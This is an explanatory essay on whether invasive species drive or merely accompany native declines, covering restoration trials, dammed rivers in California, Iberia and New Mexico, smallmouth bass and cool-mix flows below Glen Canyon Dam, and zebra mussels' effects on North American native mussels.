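Reid, Morin and colleagues (2009), in *Does Invasive Plant Management Aid the Restoration of Natural Ecosystems?*, say managers can either choose less degraded sites, where natives are more likely to return unaided, or add work that helps natives recover. Choosing less degraded sites is usually cheaper, since they still have their own seed and need less repair, but it leaves the most degraded sites untreated.

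On degraded ground, sowing without control is likely to waste seed. *Using Management to Determine Drivers of Alien Plant Invasion* (2015), a commentary, cites an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which failure to control an invasive herb limited restoration with or without native plantings. If the Galápagos figures held for planted seedlings, a manager who left the invader in place would need to plant about eight times as many to establish the same number of trees.

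Removing invasive plants without sowing natives wastes effort because the cleared ground is open to the next invader. *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism* supports giving natives a head start, so they occupy a site before invaders do. The best time to sow is therefore soon after clearing, once any herbicide has broken down.

Habitat repair matters most where the disturbance continues. HilleRisLambers and colleagues estimate that less grazing could more than double the abundance of native annuals in the pasture they studied, though only in the long term. They do not expect it to eliminate the exotic grasses, which compete as well as the natives do. Natives have returned slowly to other ungrazed grassland, so sowing them would probably speed up the gain. Liu and colleagues recommend both less grazing and nitrogen fertiliser for the Tianshan steppe. The fertiliser is riskier,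 because added nitrogen often reduces the number of plant species in grassland.

Leaving the invader in place is sometimes the best decision. Bieberich and colleagues would control balsam only at sites of particular conservation value, because it is already common across central Europe, costs a lot to control and does fairly little harm. At other sites, they suggest reducing the nutrients that reach rivers, which is worth doing anyway and may also make the banks less suitable for balsam.

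## Non-native fishes in dammed rivers of California, New Mexico and Iberia

Most of the plant trials removed the invader and left the disturbance in place. A dammed river allows the opposite test, because the dam's operators can change the flow without removing the non-native fish. A lawsuit forced operators to change the flow in Putah Creek, a tributary of the Sacramento River in northern California, and researchers counted the fish for years before and after the change.

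### What a dam changes

A river's flow regime is the size, timing, duration and variability of its flows over the year. In a Mediterranean climate, rivers flood in winter and spring and shrink in the dry summer. A dam evens out these flows by holding back the floods in its reservoir. Operators release the water later at a steadier rate or divert it to farms and towns. Upstream of the dam, running water becomes a lake. A dam can also cool or warm the river downstream. Water from the bottom of a deep reservoir is cold, as on the Colorado River, while the small flow left after diversion warms quickly in summer.

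Most of California's native fishes spawn between mid-February and mid-April and need a rise in flow or flooded ground to start. Kiernan, Moyle and Crain (2012), in *Restoring native fish assemblages to a regulated California stream*, add that non-native fishes often cope badly with the region's floods and low flows, which can wash them away, kill them or ruin a year's breeding. Floods also clean and rearrange the riverbed. Bonar (2016), in *An Overview of Stream Flow Effects on Western Native/Nonnative Fish Interactions*, notes that many non-native fishes are better suited to slow, pooled water. A dam that stops the floods therefore removes the natives' signal to spawn and prevents regular losses among the non-natives.

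Reservoirs are also a source of invaders, because fish stocked in them can spread into the river below. In *Fish Invasions in California Watersheds*, Marchetti, Light and colleagues (2004) found that deliberately stocked fishes were strongly associated with dams.

A dam can harm native fish directly, by spoiling their habitat, or indirectly, by helping fish that eat or compete with them. Moyle (2003) describes the indirect route, in which altered flows favour non-native fishes and these fishes then change the community further, as in the back-seat driver model.

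### Putah Creek

The Putah Diversion Dam, built in 1957, sends most of Putah Creek's water into a canal for Solano County. About 37 km of creek lie below it. From 1970 the dam released water on a fixed schedule that kept only about the first 5 km flowing permanently. In the summer of 1989, the third year of a five-year drought, more than 32 km dried up and fish died.

A local group, the Putah Creek Council, sued the irrigation district and the county water agency. Jacinto, Fangue and colleagues (2023) explain that its case relied on a state law requiring fish below dams to be kept in "good condition". In 1996 the court ordered a 50% increase in the minimum releases, and in May 2000 the parties signed a settlement, the Putah Creek Accord.

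The Accord requires a three-day pulse of water between mid-February and the end of March to set off spawning, followed by a month of raised flow. A year-round minimum keeps the whole creek running, except in severe droughts, when a smaller release has to keep at least the upper part wet. Another pulse, in November or December, draws Chinook salmon upstream. Average flow after the Accord was 47% higher in April and 63% higher in May than before it. In most years this took only a little more water in total, so the new regime followed the natural timing of flows but not their natural volume.

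Researchers sampled six sites, from just below the dam to 30 km downstream, every autumn from 1991 to 2008 except 1992. They stunned fish with an electric current, netted them, identified and counted them, and then released them. Over 17 surveys they caught 13 native and 22 non-native species.

In 1991 native fish outnumbered non-natives only at the site just below the dam, where they remained the majority throughout the study. By the end, they also dominated the sites 6, 16 and 21 km downstream. Their share of the catch rose by 39% at 16 km and 49% at 21 km. These are presumably percentage points, since natives had been a small minority there.

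Non-native fish still dominate from about 25 km downstream, as the planners had expected. The creek there is slow and warm, with large pools over sand and clay, which suits bluegill, largemouth bass and other sunfishes that nest on the bottom. At the lowest site, the new flows shifted the non-native fish from short-lived species such as mosquitofish to longer-lived bass and bluegill. One native, the Sacramento blackfish, disappeared from the downstream sites for reasons that Kiernan and colleagues could not establish.

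### How much the new flows achieved

Most of the natives' gains came before the Accord. From 1997 a run of wet years made the reservoir overflow, and the creek received floods of more than 300 cubic metres per second. By 1999 the native share had risen sharply at the four upper sites, as Sacramento suckers and pikeminnows multiplied. In 2001 Marchetti and Moyle cited this as evidence that a more natural flow regime would help native fish. Kiernan and colleagues credit the Accord with keeping the gains through later dry years, including 2001, 2002 and 2007.

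That is a reasonable reading, but the study had no comparison stream, so it cannot show what would have happened without the Accord. The years before 2000 are also a poor baseline because they begin at the end of a severe drought, when native fish were probably unusually scarce, and include the larger releases the court ordered in 1996. The early gains make it hard to tell how much the spring pulses added, but they are not evidence that better flows failed to help. At the 16 and 21 km sites, spring flow accounted for 30% and 36% of the variation in the native share. Nearer the dam, the relationship was also positive but not statistically significant.

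Yarnell, Baruch and colleagues (2025) later used 25 years of fish records (archived as *Data for: Mimicking functional elements of the natural flow regime*) to estimate how native and non-native fish responded to each part of the flow regime, such as the autumn pulse. Native fish did better as the length of the dry season, the size of the autumn pulse and the timing of the wet season moved closer to natural conditions. If so, the spring releases at the centre of the Accord were only part of what helped. My Water Quality's *Putah Creek Case Study* adds that flows may not work unless people also repair the channel, which could explain the poor results in the heavily modified lower reaches.

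Putah Creek looks like a test of restoring habitat without removing the non-native fishes. Along about 20 km of the creek, native fishes recovered and non-native fishes declined, as the passenger model predicts. Farther downstream, the non-native fishes persisted, as established back-seat drivers might.

But the floods removed many of the invaders. Kiernan and colleagues think the natives recovered because high water displaced non-native fish and the spring releases gave natives good conditions for breeding, and that both were probably necessary. Because the same change in flow removed invaders and repaired habitat, the result is consistent with the non-native fish being either passengers, which had no effect on the natives, or back-seat drivers, which had suppressed the natives until the floods removed them.

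The non-native fishes never disappeared completely. In 1998 green sunfish jumped to 34% of the catch just below the dam, probably because a spill had washed them out of the reservoir or because they had bred well after the floods removed some of the natives. After another year of high and variable flows, they fell to 3%. In September 2011 a restoration crew drained two deep pools about 4 km below the dam and found that natives made up 98% and 97% of the fish. Ten non-native species were still present in small numbers. At that density they evidently do not prevent natives from dominating, but they could multiply if the old flow schedule returned.

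### How path analysis separates the causes

Flow and non-native fish changed together in a single creek, but they vary more independently across many sites. Some stretches have good habitat and many invaders, while others have poor habitat and few invaders, so researchers can test statistically whether habitat or the number of invaders better predicts the loss of native fish.

Path analysis starts with a diagram of arrows, each standing for a proposed cause. The analyst uses regression to estimate a coefficient for every arrow, usually on a scale where 0 means no effect. Multiplying the coefficients along a route gives the indirect effect.

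In an example with invented figures, dams raise the number of invaders by 0.5, invaders lower the number of natives by 0.6, and dams also directly lower the number of natives by 0.1.

indirect effect of dams = 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30

total effect of dams = −0.10 + (−0.30) = −0.40

Three-quarters of the harm from dams therefore passes through the invaders.

The same method can test the driver and passenger models against each other. Each model leaves out certain arrows, and so predicts how strongly the variables should be correlated. A passenger model has no arrow from invaders to natives. The two are correlated only because dams affect both, so the correlation should be 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20. But in data that follow the invented coefficients, the correlation is −0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.65. Natives are much scarcer where invaders are abundant than the effects of dams can explain, so the passenger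 model does not fit the data.

A driver model includes the arrow from invaders to natives but omits the direct one from dams to natives. It predicts a correlation between dams and natives of 0.5 × (−0.65), or about −0.33, whereas the true correlation is −0.40. This error is much smaller, and a test with a modest number of sites might not detect it.

### California's watersheds

Light and Marchetti (2007), in *Distinguishing Between Invasions and Habitat Changes as Drivers of Diversity Loss*, applied path analysis to California's watersheds. They measured the decline of native fish by the number of species of conservation concern, adjusting for the total number of native species. This adjustment matters because watersheds with more native species have more to lose, and Marchetti and colleagues had found that the watersheds with the most native species also had the most non-native ones.

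The driver model fitted best. Watersheds with more non-native species had more native species in trouble, while development and changes to river flow had no direct effect once the analysis included non-native species. Light and Marchetti concluded that invasions were the main direct cause of California's fish extinctions and declines, and that altered habitat harmed native fish mostly by supporting non-native ones.

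In Light and Marchetti's driver model, dams can increase the number of invaders, so its "drivers" include back-seat drivers. The analysis is also coarse, because a watershed can contain many non-native species in some streams and many declining natives in others.

### The Guadiana

Hermoso, Clavero and colleagues (2011), in *Invasive species and habitat degradation in Iberian streams*, worked at a finer scale, sampling stretches of stream at least 100 metres long where possible. Their 170 sites were in the basin of the Guadiana, a river of south-western Spain and Portugal with 88 large reservoirs and more than 200 small ones. They caught 14 native species, nearly two-thirds of them threatened. The most widespread invaders were pumpkinseed sunfish, found at 44% of sites, and mosquitofish, at 38%.

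An earlier study of the same basin found fewer native and more invasive species where habitat was degraded, and suggested that degradation might be the leading cause of both. Hermoso and colleagues therefore measured several possible causes together. They summarised land use, water quality and riverbank condition in two scores for degradation, and a site's position between headwaters and lower river in a third. They also recorded the distance to the nearest reservoir and the abundance of invasive fish.

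They measured the state of the native fish by the number of native species and by an index of biotic integrity. The index runs from 0 to 10 and compares the native species at a site with those expected there without major disturbance or invaders.

The study compared three path models. In the driver model, degradation and reservoirs could affect natives only through invasive fish. The passenger model left out any effect of invasive fish on natives, and the full model included every link. The table gives the P values from the test of fit. A low value indicates a poor fit, because the model's predictions differ from the data by more than expected by chance.

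| Model | Biotic integrity | Number of native species |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Passenger | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Full | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The passenger model failed for both measures. The driver model was adequate for biotic integrity but not for the number of species, which also depended on the general level of degradation. Hermoso and colleagues suspect that the effect of degradation arose because degradation varies along the river, since it disappeared in the index of biotic integrity, which already accounts for a site's position.

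Separate multiple regressions gave the same ranking. For biotic integrity, the best model contained only the abundance of invasive fish, with a coefficient of −0.432. No other factor in the other plausible models was significant or had a coefficient beyond ±0.13. For the number of native species, the coefficient for invasive fish in the best model was −0.720. The coefficient for position along the river was −0.509, which means there were more native species downstream. Neither degradation score was significant.

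Invasive fish were most abundant downstream and near reservoirs, regardless of the condition of the banks and water. Hermoso and colleagues think these fish need stable water, which reservoirs provide and small Mediterranean streams do not. The lower river should naturally hold the most native species, but the invaders obscured this pattern until the analysis accounted for their abundance.

The team also tested whether each invader did more harm in degraded places. They divided the sites into four groups along each gradient and compared the slope of native decline against invader abundance. The slopes did not differ significantly for any gradient. This suggests the numerical pathway, in which reservoirs are associated with more invaders and the harm rises with their number. Each group had only about 40 sites, so the test could have missed a modest difference in slope.

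### Why the surveys give invaders a direct role

Both surveys attribute direct harm to invaders because native fish are worse off where invaders are more numerous, even after the analysis accounts for measured changes to habitat. This is stronger evidence than merely finding invaders where natives are missing, but something other than harm from the invaders could explain it.

Hermoso and colleagues may have missed a cause because they could not include the diversion of water for farming, which is heavy in parts of the basin and worsens summer droughts. This is a serious gap, because work on Putah Creek suggests that the amount and timing of flow matter a great deal. Their finding that degradation played no active role applies to land use, pollution and damaged banks, but it is weak evidence about flow, which their models represented only by distance to a reservoir.

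Causation could also run the other way, as it seems to with fire ants, with native fishes declining first and letting the invaders in. None of the three Guadiana models included that possibility. The regressions also explained only 13% of the variation in biotic integrity and 17% of the variation in the number of native species, so most of the difference between sites came from something else.

Even if invaders do the direct damage, killing them may not be the best remedy. If dams harm native fish mainly by making invaders more abundant, restoring the flow should reduce the number of invaders and help the natives, as it seems to have done in Putah Creek. Hermoso and colleagues want managers to concentrate on invasive fish, but the methods they list include making flows below dams more natural, as well as eradicating invaders and stopping fish from spreading from reservoirs.

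### The Gila River

The upper Gila in New Mexico has no large dam to alter its flow. *Effects of nonnative species on food web structure and variability* (Pilger, Gido and Propst, 2009) describes it as one of the few unimpounded basins left in North America. If a natural flow regime were enough to protect native fish, they should be secure there.

In *Natural flow regimes, nonnative fishes, and native fish persistence*, Propst, Gido and Stefferud (2008) analysed 19 years of data from six sites. Native fish were densest in a wet period at the start and declined in a dry period near the end. Non-native fish, especially predators, generally showed the opposite pattern. The researchers concluded that the constant presence of non-natives, combined with naturally low flows, had reduced native species and put the community at risk, and that a natural flow regime alone was unlikely to save it.

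The effects of drought and predators are hard to separate in this record because predators increased as the water fell. Native fish have long lived with dry spells in the region, so ordinary drought alone is unlikely to explain their decline. Pilger and colleagues also report that the ranges of native fish shrank severely as smallmouth bass and yellow bullhead, a catfish, arrived in the basin.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for drought. At a site on the Gila's West Fork, researchers rarely found warm-water non-natives, though trout, which are possible predators, were present in most years. The U.S. Forest Service's *Gila Forks Inventory* (2009) reports that fish there were still considerably scarcer in 2008 than around 1990. *Anomalous droughts, not invasion, decrease persistence of native fishes*, by Ruhí, Holmes and colleagues, examines unexpected floods and droughts in an Arizona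 desert river and attributes the loss to droughts. An unusually severe drought could harm even fish adapted to ordinary ones. The Gila record is therefore better evidence that natural flow is not enough to protect fish than that predators caused the decline.

A removal trial could help settle whether non-native fish are driving the decline of native fish. *Nonnative removal and food web interactions in the Gila River, New Mexico* (Gido, Propst and colleagues, 2009) describes an effort, begun in 2006, to remove non-native fish from a 4.8 km reach with nets and electric current. Such trials are difficult in an open river because non-native fish can swim back in.

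### Two rivers in dry years

Native fish did well in wet years in both Putah Creek and the Gila. In dry years, they remained dominant in upper Putah Creek but declined in the Gila. However, the Putah Creek study measured the native share of the catch, while the Gila study measured the density of native fish. The native share can hold steady even as all the fish become scarcer.

The dam may account for part of the difference. Its operators have to release cool water into Putah Creek through the summer, even in most dry years, whereas no one can supplement the Gila's flow. Putah Creek's flows are therefore better for native fish in a drought than a fully natural regime might be.

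Together with other California streams that Hermoso and colleagues cite, the two rivers give something like the four cells of a factorial experiment:

| | Non-native fish rare or absent | Non-native fish well established |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or partly natural flow | Upper Putah Creek since 1999: natives dominate | Upper Gila: natives decline in dry years |
| Altered habitat | Some California streams: natives persist | Most of Putah Creek in 1991: natives are a minority |

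Natives persist in both cases where non-native fish are scarce, which supports a direct role for the invaders. But these are different rivers with different species, and the conditions were not randomly assigned. In Putah Creek, the change in flow was also a major reason the non-natives became scarce.

Managers' options depend largely on whether a river has a dam they can adjust. Below a dam, changing the releases can discourage non-native fish and help natives breed. This takes little extra water, but the reservoir will keep supplying new invaders. On a river like the upper Gila, where the flow is still natural, Propst, Gido and Stefferud recommend keeping it that way and suppressing or excluding non-native fish where natives remain strongest.

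## Smallmouth bass below Glen Canyon Dam

More natural flows helped native fish and hurt invasive fish in Putah Creek. On the Colorado River, warmer summer water is closer to natural conditions but helps both native and invasive fish. Managers there have had to choose between cooling the river to stop smallmouth bass from breeding, which reduces hydropower generation, and catching the bass a few at a time.

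Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, holds back the Colorado River to form Lake Powell. Below the dam, the river enters the Grand Canyon, home to the largest population of humpback chub, a native fish federally listed as threatened. People stocked smallmouth bass, an invasive predator, for sport fishing in the upper Colorado basin in the late 1960s and in Lake Powell in the 1980s.

### How a falling reservoir let the bass in

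The dam's turbines draw water through intakes at a fixed height, while bass keep to the warm layer near the lake's surface. When the lake is full, the intakes take cold water from well below the bass. But people have overused the river, and *Can fish survive West's megadrought?* reports that it has produced less water above the dam each decade. As the lake drops, the warm layer sinks towards the intakes, and warm water and bass pass through the turbines.

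The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, reviewed the invasion in *LTEMP SEIS Cool Mix Flow Summary Report* (Mihalevich and Hines, 2025). Crews had occasionally caught bass below the dam since 2003, but the cold water seems to have kept the fish from breeding much. Bass start to spawn once the water has stayed at 16 °C for several days. In 2022, water released from the dam reached 21 °C, a record at the time and 6.5 °C above the average yearly maximum of the previous decade.

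Biologists found young bass below the dam on 1 July 2022, the National Park Service announced in *Invasive smallmouth bass found in Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam* (2022). The Associated Press (2022) reported three fish, while Mihalevich and Hines mention only one. Monitoring in 2022 and 2023 found more than 1,100 bass in the first 50 km or so of river.

A preliminary genetic study traced the young bass of 2022 to at least 94 pairs of parents. It could not establish whether the young bass had hatched in the river or in the lake and then passed through the dam. The difference matters because cooling the river can stop bass from breeding there but not keep young ones from arriving.

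### Cold water and the humpback chub

Before the dam, the river warmed every summer, and its native fish are adapted to that warmth. Humpback chub need water of about 12 °C to grow. When Lake Powell was full, the dam released water too cold for them to grow well, but the cold also kept bass from breeding. In the decade before 2022, the warmest releases averaged about 14.5 °C, which was warm enough for chub to grow but too cold for bass to spawn.

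The chub have benefited from the warmer river. According to a Bureau of Reclamation meeting summary (2026), warm water had sped up their growth and recruitment, and they were abundant in the western Grand Canyon and in the Little Colorado River, a tributary. AI wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors, but separate measurements also show chub growing faster in warmer water. In 2021 the government changed the chub's status from endangered to threatened.

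The dam therefore harms the chub directly by cooling the river and protects them indirectly by discouraging bass. It is also a physical barrier that has kept many predators out of the Grand Canyon (Fortune, 2026). Chub numbers alone show only the net result of these effects.

Harm to chub from bass in the Grand Canyon is still a forecast. The main chub population lives near the mouth of the Little Colorado, about 120 km below the dam. By the end of 2024, nobody had caught a bass more than about 52 km below the dam, although water samples contained traces of bass DNA as far down as 86 km. The best reason to expect harm is that bass have devastated chub and other native fish upstream of Lake Powell, according to *Feds nix Grand Canyon fish protection flows*.

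The chub were doing well when the bass arrived, so if the chub now decline, the passenger model will be hard to defend. But a decline would not prove that bass alone caused it, because other predators also benefit from warm water.

### Poison, nets and a new channel

The National Park Service first tried to clear the bass from a slough, a warm backwater about 6 km below the dam. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported plans for a first treatment in 2022 with rotenone, a fish poison made from plant roots. For another treatment in August 2023, the agency planned to seal the mouth of the slough with a fabric barrier and add a second chemical to neutralise the poison before it reached the river (National Park Service, 2023).

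Poisoning and catching smallmouth bass did not stop them from breeding again in 2023, while the river was still warm. Near the chub, the water was warmer than 15.5 °C on 156 days in 2022 and 152 days in 2023. Catch rates peaked in October 2023, when the year's young had grown large enough to catch.

In 2024 crews closed off the lower slough with a net and removed the fish inside. That October they took 25,161 green sunfish, another non-native species, out of the upper slough. The agencies then cut a channel to let the river flow through the backwater, and finished it in June 2025, according to the National Park Service (2025). The water there was cooler by August, according to minutes from the Bureau of Reclamation (2025).

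The new channel works less well when the river is low. It is meant to produce a current of about 0.3 metres per second, fast enough to push bass off their nests, when the dam releases 340 cubic metres per second. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* (2026) projected releases of no more than about 255 cubic metres per second in the summer of 2026, and a current slow enough for bass to nest.

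### Cooling the river

The dam has a second set of outlets about 30 metres below the turbine intakes. They release colder water but generate no electricity. In July 2024 the government approved "cool mix" flows, which blend water from the two levels to keep the river below 15.5 °C. The total volume released over the year stays the same.

A simple formula gives the share of water that must come from the deep outlets:

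deep share = (turbine water temperature − target) ÷ (turbine water temperature − deep water temperature)

Suppose the deep water is at 9 °C and the target at the dam is 15 °C. A third of the release must bypass the turbines if the turbine water is at 18 °C, and half if it is at 21 °C. (These temperatures are invented, and the real calculation also allows for the river warming or cooling downstream.) Cool mix therefore diverts the most water from the turbines when the lake is low and its releases are warm, which is also when bass are most likely to get through the dam.

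Operators used cool mix in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 32.5% of the water bypassed the turbines, mostly at night and in the morning, when demand for power was lower. For 2025, the Bureau chose a shorter season and a shorter stretch of river to reduce the cost (Hammen, Mihalevich and colleagues, 2025, *Two Years of Cool-Mix Flows*).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main period of cooling | 9 July to 18 November | 12 August to about 20 October |
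| Distance below the dam to be kept under 15.5 °C | about 120 km | about 75 km |
| Cost of replacement power | $19.0 million | $6.1–6.5 million |
| Young bass hatched that year | none found | none confirmed |
| Bass caught | 252 | about 82% fewer |

Near the chub, the river exceeded 15.5 °C on 29 days in 2024, including some before the cooling began. Mihalevich and Hines estimate that it would have done so on about 135 days without cool mix. Bass hatched in 2022 and 2023 grew only 8–9 mm between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, compared with about 25 mm for bass over the previous year. Slow growth probably kept many of them from reaching breeding size by 2025.

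In *Response of Smallmouth Bass and Other Species to Cool Mix*, a preliminary US Geological Survey analysis, Yackulic and Deemer (2026) estimate that the bass population would have doubled without the 2024 flows. The estimate comes from a model because there was no uncooled river for comparison. The effect of the flows is hard to isolate because crews were also removing bass and had netted off a known breeding site, cold fish may be harder to catch, and the lake's level affects how many young bass come through the dam.

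Even so, cooling is probably the main reason bass stopped breeding. Bass bred in the warm summer of 2023 despite removal, but researchers found no young in 2024, even though they searched well beyond the slough. In earlier Park Service modelling, releases below 16 °C were potentially the best way to prevent a lasting population.

The cooling slowed the growth of young chub. Near the Little Colorado, they grew 7.6 mm a month, about 4 mm (roughly a third) less than researchers would have expected without cool mix. That growth was still average for the Grand Canyon, and Yackulic and Deemer think an effect on the population is unlikely. Cool mix also helped rainbow trout grow, which is good for anglers but less good for young chub, because trout eat them.

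In 2024 the experiment also reduced the dam's output by 372,341 megawatt-hours, about a third of what it could have generated during the experiment. The Western Area Power Administration, which sells the power, bought replacement power with money from a fund that also pays for upkeep, and it put off $6.8 million of capital projects as a result.

### The summer of 2026

Few bass seemed to be left by 2026. Crews found five in more than 20 days or nights of sampling that spring. But Lake Powell was falling to record lows after the worst snowpack on record, and officials expected the river below the dam to be warmer than ever.

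At Lees Ferry, about 25 km below the dam, the river stayed above the 15.5 °C trigger from 2 July, according to data in KNAU's *Protections for Grand Canyon native fish in limbo* (2026). On 6 August the Bureau announced it would not use cool mix that year, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns". The power administration had estimated a third season could cost as much as $40 million. WTOP News's *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026) put the river at about 20.5 °C, and by September it had reached about 21 °C. KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026) described the river below Lake Powell as the warmest it had been since the dam was completed.

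The Bureau chose to expand removal and alter more backwaters instead. This was close to the strategy that failed to stop bass from breeding in 2023, and the river was warmer this time. Fewer adult bass and the agencies' reshaping of the main breeding slough improved the odds. But the reshaped slough worked least well at the low flows the Bureau expected.

The summer of 2026 could provide the comparison that the cool mix trials lacked. Finding many young bass from that year would strengthen the case for cooling, but crews would first need to find out where the fish hatched, because more young bass may also have passed through the turbines while the lake was at record lows. Genetic tests of bass from both sides of the dam could help.

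Heavy rain in October raised the river to at least 595 cubic metres per second, its highest flow since April 2023 (KJZZ, *Heavy rain boosts Colorado River in Grand Canyon to highest water level*, 2026), but it came too late to cool the river during the summer. On 19 November the Center for Biological Diversity gave notice of its intent to sue the Bureau and the US Fish and Wildlife Service (*Lawsuit Launched to Protect Threatened Fish in Grand Canyon*, 2026). The Center wants cool mix to be compulsory whenever the river passes a set temperature. The government had 60 days to respond (KJZZ, *Environmental group moves to sue feds over Colorado River fish protections*, 2026), so the dispute was still open at the end of the year.

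### What bass need to stay

Bass are already well established upstream of Lake Powell. Crews have removed them by electrofishing for about two decades, including from the Yampa River, which has few dams. Bass have persisted there under a largely natural flow regime, so they can survive without a dam altering the river. The length of the campaign also suggests that electrofishing can limit bass numbers but is unlikely to eliminate them.

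On the Green River, managers now time releases from Flaming Gorge Dam to disrupt bass spawning. Males guard their nests in slow water, and a pulse of faster water can drive them off and wash away the eggs or young. The releases have to coincide with nesting, but they can be brief because they rely on current more than cold. In 2026 the government was also releasing water from Flaming Gorge to help maintain Lake Powell's water level.

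To establish a population below Glen Canyon Dam, smallmouth bass needed a way through the turbines and water warm enough for breeding. Once enough adults have arrived to sustain the population, it no longer depends on more bass passing through the dam. A barrier at the intakes would then keep out new bass but would not stop the existing ones from breeding. Each new generation still requires warm water, although adults can survive cold summers and breed when the river warms again. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Modeled smallmouth bass entrainment and population growth rates in the Colorado River* (2026) separately estimates passage through the dam and population growth below it for 2027–2060 under eight river management plans.

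An early response is valuable. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *'Cool Mix' flows resume at Glen Canyon Dam* (2025), officials warned that controlling bass once they are established below the dam would be "difficult, expensive, and likely unsuccessful". The Bureau is studying barriers to keep fish away from the intakes and equipment to control the temperature of the water entering them. The temperature equipment could cool the river without sending water around the turbines, but only while Lake Powell has enough cold water within the equipment's reach.

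## Zebra mussels and North America's native mussels

North America's native freshwater mussels had been declining for most of a century when the zebra mussel (*Dreissena polymorpha*), a small Eurasian species, reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s. Native mussels then died in enormous numbers. Ecologists disagree about how much to blame the zebra mussel, because people had already reduced the native populations.

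Most of North America's native mussels are unionids. *Impending extinctions of North American freshwater mussels (Unionoida) following the zebra mussel* (Ricciardi, Neves and Rasmussen, 1998) puts the North American total at 297 species, a third of the world's freshwater mussels. It lists 35 of these as presumed extinct since about 1900 and roughly another 60% as threatened by habitat damage.

Dams did much of this damage. A unionid larva must live as a parasite on a suitable fish before it can grow into a mussel, and dams keep the fish from moving along the river. Dams also alter the flow and let silt build up. In some American rivers, they eliminated 30–60% of the mussel species. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, also list water diversion, erosion, pesticides and nutrient pollution, which can strip the water of oxygen, as causes. People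 also harvested mussels to make buttons, and later for the pearl industry. In the 1990s the United States was still exporting thousands of tonnes of shell a year to Japanese pearl producers.

### How zebra mussels kill

Zebra mussels fasten themselves to hard surfaces with sticky threads, which no native freshwater mollusc in North America can do. Lake beds are mostly soft, and a native mussel sits half-buried with one end of its shell in the water, so its shell is often the best hard surface available. A thick coating of zebra mussels can stop the native mussel from burrowing or from opening its shell to feed and breathe. The native mussel then uses up its energy reserves and in effect starves.

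Zebra mussels can also starve native mussels without touching them, by filtering microscopic algae out of the water. In the Hudson River, the mass of algae fell by about 80% after zebra mussel numbers rose sharply in late 1992, according to Strayer, Malcom and Cid (2009) in *Recovery(?) of native bivalves following the zebra mussel invasion*.

Ricciardi, Neves and Rasmussen gathered records from eight lakes and stretches of river with dense zebra mussels. At all eight, native mussel populations fell by more than 90% within four to eight years. Peak densities ranged from 3,200 zebra mussels per square metre in Lake St Clair to 342,000 in western Lake Erie. In *Zebra mussel infestation of unionid bivalves (Unionidae) in North America* (1996), Schloesser, Nalepa and Mackie estimated that nearly all native mussels die when zebra mussels average more than 5,000–6,000 per square metre, each native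 carries more than 100–200 of them, and many young zebra mussels are also settling.

Ricciardi (2004), in *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction*, cites two kinds of evidence that zebra mussels, rather than some other damage that worsened in the same years, caused the native mussels' decline. Researchers who cleaned the zebra mussels off native shells found that the natives survived better, which amounts to a removal experiment on individual animals. Others marked natives and searched for them later. They found that survival was high where zebra mussels were scarce and fell as zebra mussel density increased, even among sites in the same habitat.

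The Asian clam (*Corbicula fluminea*), another invader, has spread through American rivers since about the 1930s and thrives in conditions that harm other bivalves. But Ricciardi and colleagues found little sign that it affects unionids, and it lives alongside dense beds of native mussels in the Mississippi basin. Native mussels weakened by dams and pollution therefore did not collapse whenever an invader arrived.

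### The exchange of 2004

Gurevitch and Padilla accepted that zebra mussels can smother native mussels, but called the invader's role in the natives' decline unclear. The decline had begun long before the 1980s, and zebra mussels had not yet driven any species extinct. According to Didham and colleagues, Gurevitch and Padilla also asked whether zebra mussels would have had the same impact if habitat damage, harvesting and pollution had not already depleted the natives. There is some reason to think they would not have, since they do the most harm to natives already under stress.

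Ricciardi replied that nobody disputes that native mussels were already declining before the invasion, but that dense zebra mussel populations had made local extinctions about ten times faster. In the St Lawrence River, several native populations had survived decades of damage and then died out within a few years of the invasion. He also objected to counting only global extinctions. A species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose most of them without being listed as extinct.

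Ricciardi made the stronger case on whether zebra mussels add to the loss. His reply is less convincing about depleted populations, because mussels that have survived decades of pollution may be easier to kill than healthy ones. A better test is to compare places with different amounts of earlier damage, and the figures behind the 1998 forecast allow a rough comparison.

### The arithmetic of the forecast

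The forecast treats species loss like compound interest in reverse. If a proportion P of the species survives after n decades, the loss per decade is

r = 1 − P^(1/n)

Oneida Lake in New York lost half its native mussel species between 1917 and 1967, which is five decades. Zebra mussels appeared in 1991, and by 1995 four of the remaining seven species had gone, which is three-sevenths surviving after 0.4 of a decade:

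before the invasion: 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13, or 13% per decade

after the invasion: 1 − (3/7)^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.88, or 88% per decade

To isolate the zebra mussels' share, the forecasters assumed that the two causes act independently, so the proportion surviving both equals the proportions surviving each one multiplied together. A proportion of 0.12 survived both causes and 0.87 would have survived the older damage alone, so the zebra mussels' own effect is 1 − 0.12/0.87, or about 86% per decade. Because the calculation assumes independence, it cannot show whether the older damage made native mussels more vulnerable.

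They repeated the calculation for four other places. The last column divides the second rate by the first:

| | Species lost per decade before | Species lost per decade after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Lake Erie | 29.1% | 100% | 3-fold |
| Presque Isle Bay, Lake Erie | 1.9% | 88.9% | 47-fold |
| Lake St Clair | 12.0% | 96.5% | 8-fold |
| Oneida Lake | 12.9% | 87.9% | 7-fold |
| Detroit River | 4.1% | 65.6% | 16-fold |
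| Geometric mean | 8.1% | 86.9% | 11-fold |

The Mississippi basin had 131 surviving native mussel species and 15 presumed extinct, a loss of 1.2% per decade. Ricciardi and colleagues multiplied that rate by ten to forecast a loss of 12% per decade. At the forecast rate, 131 species would fall to about 89 in thirty years, compared with 126 at the old rate. They warned that zebra mussels and habitat damage together threatened more than 60 species found nowhere else. They thought 12% was probably too low, because 46 of the 131 species were already endangered or threatened. If all 46 died out within a century even without zebra mussels, the background rate would be 4.2% per decade, and ten times that is 42%.

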